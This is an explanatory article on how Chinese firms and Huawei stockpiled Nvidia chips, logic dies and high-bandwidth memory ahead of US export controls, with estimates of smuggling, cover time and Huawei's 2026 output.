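# Stockpiling AI chips and chipmaking equipment against sanctions and supply disruption

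## What goes into an AI chip, and who can cut off the supply?

Stockpiling AI chips and chipmaking equipment means buying them before an expected sanction or supply failure. The best-documented case is that of Chinese technology firms, whose purchases the United States has restricted in successive rounds since 2022. The restrictions are effective because a handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the hardest parts of an AI chip and the machines needed to produce them. A stockpile lets a buyer keep operating for a while after deliveries stop, which makes a government's threat to cut off supply less effective.

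### The parts of an accelerator

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. "Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package with several dies inside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes two core components: the logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data and feeds it to the logic die fast enough to keep it running. Each unit of HBM is a vertical stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer.

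Packaging joins logic to memory. The logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and thousands of short connections run between them. Memory on a separate circuit board could not deliver data nearly as fast. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers also use the interposer to combine several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

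A firm that runs short of one part cannot finish its chips, even if it has plenty of the others. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI identifies as the main limit on its output in 2026.

Because chips differ in processing power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a model that first shipped in 2022) with the same rated processing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100-equivalents, and that Huawei will produce 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips. It probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

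### Who makes each part

To make a logic die, a factory takes a silicon wafer through a long series of machines. Lithography tools print the circuit pattern with light, deposition tools lay down thin films, and etching tools cut the pattern into them. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. Older lithography tools use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory can print finer patterns with them by printing one layer in several passes, but this slows output and raises cost and risk.

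SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to work this way because export controls bar it from buying EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is half the density of the process TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Memory makers print DRAM dies with the same families of machines and then need bonding equipment to stack them. Packaging plants have their own specialised tools.

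Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on supply-chain chokepoints, compiles market shares for most of these steps. The table uses its figures except in the memory (HBM) row, which uses newer figures for the second quarter of 2026 from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Step | Leading suppliers | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Nvidia (United States) | 86% |
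| Leading-edge logic dies | Factories in Taiwan, chiefly TSMC's | 92% |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% |
| Advanced packaging (TSMC's CoWoS method) | TSMC | 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | Five firms, from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan | 70% |
| Chip-design software | Three firms | 74% |
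| Blank silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% |

The Taiwan figure is the least reliable, because Akimitsu labels it as 2025 data but cites a 2021 study. The HBM shares change quickly. SK Hynix held 64% a year earlier, and Samsung's share has more than doubled since. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, raised its share of the general DRAM market from 4% to 10% over the same year, but Counterpoint Research's HBM ranking includes only the three foreign firms.

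Akimitsu also concludes that the danger of such concentration lies in losing the supply of an input rather than paying more for it. If an input costs *p* per unit, a product needs *x* units of it, and the whole product costs *C*, then the input's share of cost is θ = *px*/*C*, and a 1% rise in *p* raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Chipmakers use so little gallium that its θ is close to zero, so even a steep price rise barely changes the cost of a chip. Without gallium, however, they cannot make the chip at all. A buyer can prepare for that loss by storing the metal. HBM makes up a much larger share of an accelerator's cost, so its price matters more, but a legal ban on HBM still works by cutting off the supply.

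### How an export control works

An export control is a legal rule that bans selling listed goods to certain buyers or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules for chips and chipmaking equipment, using three main instruments.

The first is the licence requirement for a type of product, which means a seller must apply to BIS before shipping. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. Officials start from refusal under a "presumption of denial" and weigh each application under "case-by-case review". A change of review policy can therefore allow or block sales while the licence requirement stays in place.

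BIS identifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as 2 × *M* × *b*, where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula doubles *M* because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above BIS's first threshold of 4,800.

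BIS can also blacklist particular firms. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to the foreign companies and people on its Entity List. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that CXMT was not on the list in September 2025 and could still buy American chipmaking equipment, and that some Chinese firms have restructured so that part of the business escapes the listing. BIS tried to close this second gap in September 2025 with a rule that extended the list to the affiliates of certain listed firms. It suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

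Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States asserts jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule applies only to specified combinations of goods, destinations, buyers and uses. BIS applied it to chips for Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips bound for China in 2022. As a result, McGuire stresses in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chinese designers may not have TSMC make their advanced AI chips and must rely on factories inside China. Washington also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls into line with its own.

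New controls take time to draft, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the process may alert firms to what is coming. General licences also let some sales continue for a period after a rule takes effect. Chinese firms can use both periods to stock up. Chinese law may also help them, because in 2020 China's antitrust regulator set terms requiring Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

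### The rules since 2022

BIS has moved the line several times, in both directions:

- **October 2022.** BIS required licences for sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which caught Nvidia's A100 and H100, and it placed some chipmaking equipment under control as well.
- **October 2023.** BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance density (processing performance divided by die area), which caught the A800 and H800 that Nvidia had designed to pass the first rule, and it added more equipment to the list.
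- **December 2024.** BIS extended the controls to HBM as a separate product, with compliance due by 31 December, and stretched the foreign direct product rule to cover more chipmaking equipment.
- **April 2025.** The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits; in August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.
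- **December 2025.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with over six times the processing power of the H20, in return for a 25% fee to the government, as a legal briefing on JD Supra recounts.
- **January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into law by moving H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to American users.
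- **November 2026.** BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that it had declined to enforce, in a rule that also restricts Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Reserves, early buying and cover time

In sanctions research, the sender is the state that imposes or threatens a sanction, and the target is the state or firm that faces it. The cut-off is when supply from the sender stops. Export controls are a form of nonkinetic coercion (pressure without physical force), as are financial sanctions and cyberattacks.

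China can also restrict supplies to the United States. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and Akimitsu writes that China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. In July 2025 BIS dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

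A cut-off can also be partial or short. The ban on selling China HBM separately took effect at the end of 2024, but Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, which contains HBM, until April 2025. BIS approved the H20 again four months later. A target that expects such a reversal needs to hold out for much less time than one that expects a permanent ban.

Press reports use "stockpiling" for both early buying, in which the buyer purchases goods before a cut-off and uses them at once, and building a reserve, in which the buyer holds goods back for use after the cut-off. A cloud company that orders next year's accelerators this year and installs them on delivery has bought early. It gets more computing power sooner, and its chips keep working after the cut-off, but it has no spares for replacing failures or building the next data centre. Both practices appear in trade statistics as a surge of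 orders before a deadline. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the buyer did with the goods afterwards, which firms seldom publish.

Cover time is how long a reserve can meet need after a cut-off. In the simplest case, the target holds *S* units, needs *d* units a month and can still obtain *s* units a month from domestic factories, smugglers or third countries. As long as *d* is larger than *s*, the cover time is *S*/(*d* − *s*). For example, a hypothetical firm that holds 600,000 stacks of memory, needs 100,000 a month and can get 40,000 a month elsewhere has a cover time of ten months. If its need doubles, the same reserve lasts less than four months. If other supply instead grows to match need before the reserve runs out, the firm no longer depends on the sender. Estimates of cover time for AI hardware therefore depend as much on forecasts of demand and domestic production as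 on the size of the stock.

The formula works best for components, because each logic die or memory stack goes into one accelerator and leaves the reserve for good. However, the components have to fit the chip being built, and the target needs a packaging plant to use them. Epoch AI points out that the Samsung memory in Huawei's reserve, mostly an older type called HBM2E, works in Huawei's Ascend 910C but does not suit its newer 950DT.

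Finished chips need no further manufacturing, so they can be used the day they leave the warehouse. But they do no computing while in storage, and they lose value as newer models overtake them. US law also treats finished chips differently from their parts. McGuire notes that the H200 contains a type of HBM that the United States bans from sale to China as a separate product, so a licence to sell the chip there also covers the memory inside it.

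Machines are a third kind of stock, because making chips doesn't use them up as it does memory. A lithography tool can print wafers for years after the sender stops selling new ones, if its owner can find spare parts and engineers to service it. The cover time of a stock of machines therefore depends more on parts and servicing than on the number of machines.

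## How did Chinese firms stock up on Nvidia chips before each ban?

Chinese firms have almost always had some warning before the US tightened its chip controls, and they have used that time to buy Nvidia chips. Their stockpiles depended more on how much Nvidia shipped before the rules took effect than on how much the firms ordered.

### From warning to stockpile

Chinese firms usually learn of a coming ban through a leak or rumour while US officials are still drafting the rule. They then order more chips than they currently need and ask for early delivery. Nvidia can meet a sudden rush only from chips it already has in stock or in production, because a new batch takes months to make. When the government announces the rule, it often sets a later date for enforcement, and sellers ship what they can before then. After that date, they need a licence to fill any remaining orders.

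Storing a chip costs money, so a firm has to judge whether a rumoured ban is likely enough to justify buying early. Suppose it will need a chip in a year. If it buys now, it loses a fraction *h* of the price to interest and depreciation. If it waits and the ban comes, it has to buy from smugglers at a mark-up of *m*, also measured as a fraction of the price. Buying now is cheaper on average when *q* × *m* is larger than *h*, where *q* is the probability of a ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which puts *m* between 0.5 and 1. If holding the chip for a year costs 20% of the price (an invented figure), the firm should buy now if it thinks the chance of a ban is above a threshold of 20% to 40%, depending on the mark-up. A firm that can install the chip immediately has almost no storage cost, so even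 a faint rumour would justify buying early.

Governments leave a gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it because companies need time to read the rule and some goods are already on their way, but the gap also gives every buyer a known deadline. When BIS tightened the chip rules on 17 October 2023, it allowed 30 days before they took effect. Within a week, the US government closed most of that gap by telling Nvidia that the licence requirement for its main data-centre chips applied at once. The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) left buyers until the end of the month, and they rushed to import it. A government can skip the gap by notifying the seller directly, as the United States did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, though by then rumours had given buyers months to prepare.

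Chinese customers bought Nvidia chips in 2022 and 2023 expecting Washington to ban the A800 and H800, as it had banned the A100 and H100. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia processors for 2024. Washington banned both chips in October 2023, so four-fifths of the orders by value were due after the ban.

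### The H20 rush of 2025

For over a year the H20 was the most powerful chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible American ban. According to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*, Reuters had noticed the surge in February and attributed it to demand for the low-cost models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Firms that needed chips to run those models would have bought heavily that winter even without the threat of a ban.

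TechNode, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that the three largest buyers, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, ordered $12 billion worth of H20s before the ban and secured about one million chips, at roughly $12,000 each. This doesn't conflict with Liu's total, which includes other companies. Many of the orders Liu counted were for an upgraded H20 with the memory that Nvidia uses in its Blackwell chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

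Far fewer chips had arrived when the government imposed the licence requirement in April. Nikkei Asia's sources said that Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth, and TechNode reported that it was unclear whether the three firms ever received the whole order. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. If Nvidia had delivered the full $16 billion ordered in early 2025, it would have sold China less than $2 billion worth in all of 2024. That is implausibly little for the best chip legally on sale there, so a large part of the 2025 orders probably never arrived.

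The H20 is also a weak chip. Epoch AI converts the $18 billion of imports into about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $12,000 each, that money would have bought 1.5 million H20s, so one H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The million chips the three firms sought would come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

After the ban, industry executives told the Financial Times that they had enough Nvidia chips to keep developing AI without interruption until early 2026, nine months to a year from April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. Chips aren't used up like fuel, so the executives presumably meant that they could keep expanding as planned until then. Nobody outside the firms could check the claim. Still, the stock would have given the firms useful time, because moving a company's systems from Nvidia's chips to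 another make would take about three months, according to the same report. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had already begun testing alternatives, including Huawei's.

Washington lifted its ban on the H20 in the summer of 2025, but Chinese regulators then discouraged firms from buying the chip. In September they told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China*. The order covered the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer product that Nvidia had built to meet the latest American limits. Several firms had started testing it and had to stop. Firms now had to use the chips they had stockpiled against American bans to cover a shortage created by Beijing.

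### How many chips came in by smuggling?

Meanwhile, smugglers kept bringing banned chips into China. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval) through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power, three times as much as all the H20s the country imported before the ban.

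Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. The researchers added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China. Then they scaled it up to include undetected cases, with a central assumption that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

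The other calculation estimates black-market sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. They added a margin for buyers who don't use dealers and got a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values from the assumed ranges, then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the one based on alleged cases.

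The detection rate matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI lets it vary between 10% and 80%, and says there isn't enough evidence to tell where in that range it lies. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on the list of cases. One is the American indictment of employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over $2.5 billion of servers, of which the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other is Bloomberg's reporting on chips that appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations on the list remain unproven.

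Epoch AI's published range is also probably too narrow. It combines two calculations by averaging them, which Epoch AI acknowledges gives a narrower range than either calculation alone. This narrowing is justified when the errors in the two calculations are independent, but here some of the same cases appear in both. An estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the newsletter ChinaTalk falls well inside Epoch AI's range, but it gives only limited support because both groups borrowed from the same earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

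Smuggling seems to increase after a ban. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter controls. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. A stockpile therefore lasts longer after a ban than it would if smuggling stayed constant.

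### Why 600,000 H200s stopped in Hong Kong

In 2026 the main obstacle shifted to the Chinese side. By May, the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, citing the Financial Times, puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per firm. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

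By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of them had arrived within four months. An H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

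Chinese officials told companies in July that they could apply for limited quantities of Nvidia chips to train models, and that these might total fewer than 200,000, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. For inference, which means running a model after training, the officials wanted firms to use Chinese processors first. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Other large internet companies later obtained similar amounts, and small numbers came in through intermediaries.

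The firms could also use H200s in Hong Kong, which lies outside China's customs border. But The Jerusalem Post reports that the city has too few suitable data centres and too little spare electricity to run them in large numbers. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, still had to approve every purchase.

Chinese regulators are holding the chips back because they worry about depending on a supplier that Washington can shut off again, and because they want to keep customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better American hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Axios noted that by September 2025 officials had come to believe that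 Chinese processors at least matched the reduced versions Nvidia could sell in China. That belief would explain the refusal of the H20, but it doesn't apply to the H200, which no Chinese chip had matched by November 2026.

A Chinese AI developer that buys an H200 gets the benefit itself, while any damage to China's chip industry falls on the country as a whole. Chinese developers compete with American ones that have newer chips and more of them, and most still train their models on Nvidia hardware. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Demand extends well beyond the internet giants. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* (2026), another Reuters report, found Chinese computing projects worth 23 billion yuan ($3.2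 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia processors, including some projects at universities and in ventures backed by local governments. That sum includes buildings and power systems as well as chips, and some of the projects are only plans.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports did not add much to Huawei's output in the short run, because in 2026 Huawei was short of HBM and could not have made many more accelerators even with more customers. The limits therefore left Chinese developers with less computing power. The case for the limits is that they could help Chinese chipmakers in later years. Developers who have to use Chinese chips for inference will adapt their software to them, and chipmakers who can count on future orders have more reason to invest in factories.

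Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Nvidia then stopped shipping China its Hopper chips, which include the H200. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company's forecasts no longer included licensed sales of these chips. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in China in the previous quarter.

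### The orders for RTX Pro 5500 cards

While the H200s were held up, Chinese firms turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card for professional workstations that needed no American licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Orders from all Chinese customers passed six million, although Nvidia expected to make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027.

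Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that the firms plan to use the cards mainly for inference. In 2025 the same companies had been reluctant to buy an earlier card of similar performance, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it too expensive for what it did. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has doubled. Kwon attributes the change in demand to the long American restrictions and a worsening shortage of computing power.

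Nvidia will fill very few of these orders soon. One source told Reuters that Nvidia had warned its partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources gave a lower figure for the next few months: tens of thousands of cards, or about 1% of orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Supply is unlikely to catch up quickly, because Nvidia is expected to reserve much of its TSMC capacity for its far more profitable Rubin chips.

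Orders on this scale are also a poor measure of need. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. If every buyer does so, the total rises without any change in what they intend to use. The orders for six million cards show that Chinese firms want far more Nvidia hardware than they can get, but probably not that they want six million cards.

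### Which of these piles is a reserve?

The H20 purchases come closest to stockpiling. In April 2025 the South China Morning Post relayed a report that Tencent and Alibaba were buying Nvidia processors from ByteDance's stockpile. If so, ByteDance had more chips than it immediately needed, and the other two chose to buy from a competitor rather than wait. The executives' claim that they had enough chips for most of a year also implies that some were still in storage. But DeepSeek's models had created a large and immediate need for computing power, so most of the H20s delivered that winter probably went straight into data centres. The rush was therefore probably mostly early buying, with some chips, it is unclear how many, held in reserve.

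Smuggled chips are better understood as continuing supply, because buyers who pay up to twice the normal price have little reason to store them. In the formula for cover time, they belong in *s*, the amount that still arrives each month, rather than the stock *S*.

Most of the 600,000 H200s blocked in Hong Kong probably do not belong to Chinese firms. If the $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's third quarter had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. Nvidia held about half a million H200s in August, and it or its partners may still own most of the Hong Kong stock. Chinese firms could get those chips only if Beijing approved the imports and Washington left the export licences in place. If a dispute led Washington to cut off supply, Beijing would have strong reason to let the chips in, but Washington could revoke the licences first. Any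 H200s that a Chinese company has already paid for and received in Hong Kong are safer, since Beijing alone decides whether they cross the border.

Chinese buyers have ordered RTX Pro 5500 cards but do not yet have a stock of them. Nvidia planned to supply the first samples in December 2026 and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kwon. A Shenzhen-listed company that ordered 20,000 cards in October warned shareholders that shortages or foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce delivery. A ban before spring 2027 would leave most of these buyers without any of the cards they ordered.

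## How long did Huawei's reserve of logic dies and memory last?

Huawei stockpiled parts for its own accelerators, which helped it increase production after the United States cut off the supply. The best available estimates suggest that its stock of TSMC logic dies lasted until about the middle of 2026, and that its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would run out by the end of that year. Chinese factories were ready to replace the logic dies by then, but not the memory.

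### Why store parts?

Huawei designs its own Ascend accelerators, so it can store logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and decide later which model to build, whereas a cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips can only store finished products. The Ascend 910B contains one logic die. According to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the 910C essentially puts two 910Bs in one package, with twice the HBM. Memory was also easier to get than finished chips, because Chinese firms could legally buy HBM until the end of 2024, two years after Washington first restricted the most powerful accelerators. Huawei had stored phone chips before an earlier ban in 2020.

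Parts are useful only in the right proportions, however. Suppose each accelerator needs *a* logic dies and *b* memory stacks, and a fraction *y* of the finished packages work. A firm with *L* dies and *H* stacks can then build

*N* = *y* × min(*L*/*a*, *H*/*b*)

accelerators, where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the two reserves at more than 2.9 million logic dies and 13 million HBM stacks. A 910C needs two dies and eight stacks, so the dies were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for about 1.6 million, before any packaging losses. Memory still became the limit, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make more dies, while hardly anyone could supply more HBM.

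### The dies from TSMC

TSMC made the 2.9 million dies despite American export controls that barred it from supplying Huawei. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The 2025 chips contain almost 1.5 million dies and the 2024 chips at least half a million. TSMC's dies could have covered both years, even if one package in five had failed. SMIC made some of the dies in those chips, so part of the TSMC stock remained in September 2025, when Patel and colleagues published their analysis. They forecast that the rest would run out within nine months.

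According to the same analysis, SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small share of its advanced production capacity, which would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. The reserve of logic dies therefore seems to have lasted until domestic supply could replace it.

The change of supplier affected the design. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because SMIC's process leaves more defects. If defects fall at random with density *D*, a die of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*DA*), so larger dies are much more likely to fail. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At that defect density, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre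 ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get about three times as many working dies per wafer, though each would have less circuitry.

### Thirteen million memory stacks

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks in total, seven million of them between the announcement of the HBM ban on 2 December 2024 and the deadline at the end of that month. Other suppliers and routes brought the reserve to 13 million. Samsung sold to Chinese customers because it had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators, and those customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

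Signals from American officials gave the buyers nine months' warning of the ban, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). The paper values the seven million stacks at over $1 billion, or roughly $150 each. At that price the whole reserve cost about $2 billion, a sixth of what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spent on their H20 orders in early 2025.

Grunewald and Akula also estimate 13 million stacks, though they attribute all of them to Samsung, and Epoch AI starts its calculation from the same number. The agreement probably reflects a shared source more than independent confirmation. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which is physical evidence that Huawei used foreign parts. The teardown can't show how many parts were left in storage.

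A rough calculation suggests that the memory should have lasted well beyond 2025. That year's 653,000 910Cs would use 5.2 million stacks. The other 152,000 Ascends, if they were all 910Bs, would use another 0.6 million, because each 910B has four 16-gigabyte stacks. That leaves more than seven million stacks, enough for another 900,000 910Cs. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

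Their forecast makes more sense after allowing for other buyers, memory lost in failed packages, and chips Huawei had already built in 2024. Epoch AI later made an assumption about each, and the table shows what those assumptions imply, in millions of stacks.

| Item | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms' purchases before the ban | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs, late 2024 and 2025 | −1.2 |
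| Used in 610,000 910Cs | −4.9 |
| Lost because one package in five failed | −1.5 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 working 910Cs. These figures depend heavily on how many earlier chips used memory from the reserve. Epoch AI counts only chips that Huawei made from late 2024 onwards. If all 507,000 Ascends in SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2024 also used this memory, and SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures are right, only about 0.6 million stacks would have remained. The forecast that the reserve would run out by the end of 2025 would then have been nearly correct.

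Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put smuggled HBM into some of its 2025 chips, which saved enough of the reserve for another 150,000 910Cs. That raises the total left for 2026 to enough memory for 430,000 chips, or about 4.3 million stacks. Huawei used roughly half a million stacks a month for 910Cs in 2025, and at that rate the reserve would have lasted until about September 2026.

Epoch AI calls the smuggling figure highly speculative. It derived the figure from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues believed that this particular trade had stopped by September 2025.

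If Huawei did enter 2026 with millions of HBM stacks, a physical shortage of memory did not limit its production in 2025. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year instead of 805,000. Huawei may have saved memory for 2026 because it expected to get no more, or its packaging plants may have been unable to work faster.

### The fall in output that didn't come

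Patel and colleagues expected that, with the foreign memory gone, Huawei would depend on the Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2026. They forecast that CXMT would produce about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei's output would then fall by more than 60%, assuming no smuggling, even though SMIC could have made enough logic dies for over five million 910Cs.

Epoch AI instead estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025:

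| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | What was left of the reserve, including stacks saved by smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM was close to the 240,000 built. This was partly luck, because the 950DT has only four HBM stacks. The 240,000 chips therefore contain about one million stacks, half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make. They did not forecast the 430,000 chips built with leftover memory or the 750,000 built without HBM. In their analysis, published ten days before Huawei announced the 950PR, they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale.

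Production of Ascend chips with HBM fell slightly, from 805,000 to 750,000. More than half of those 750,000 still depended on the old reserve. Huawei kept making the older 910C to use up that reserve, because the 950DT needs faster, 24-gigabyte memory stacks.

These figures are estimates for a year that has not ended. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plan. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, which supports the total but doesn't confirm that Huawei built them.

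### What the slower memory cost

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* reports that Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already made in large quantities. A purported picture of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C, 128 gigabytes, but can move only 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half the 910C's rate. The 950DT, which has HBM, can move 4 terabytes a second.

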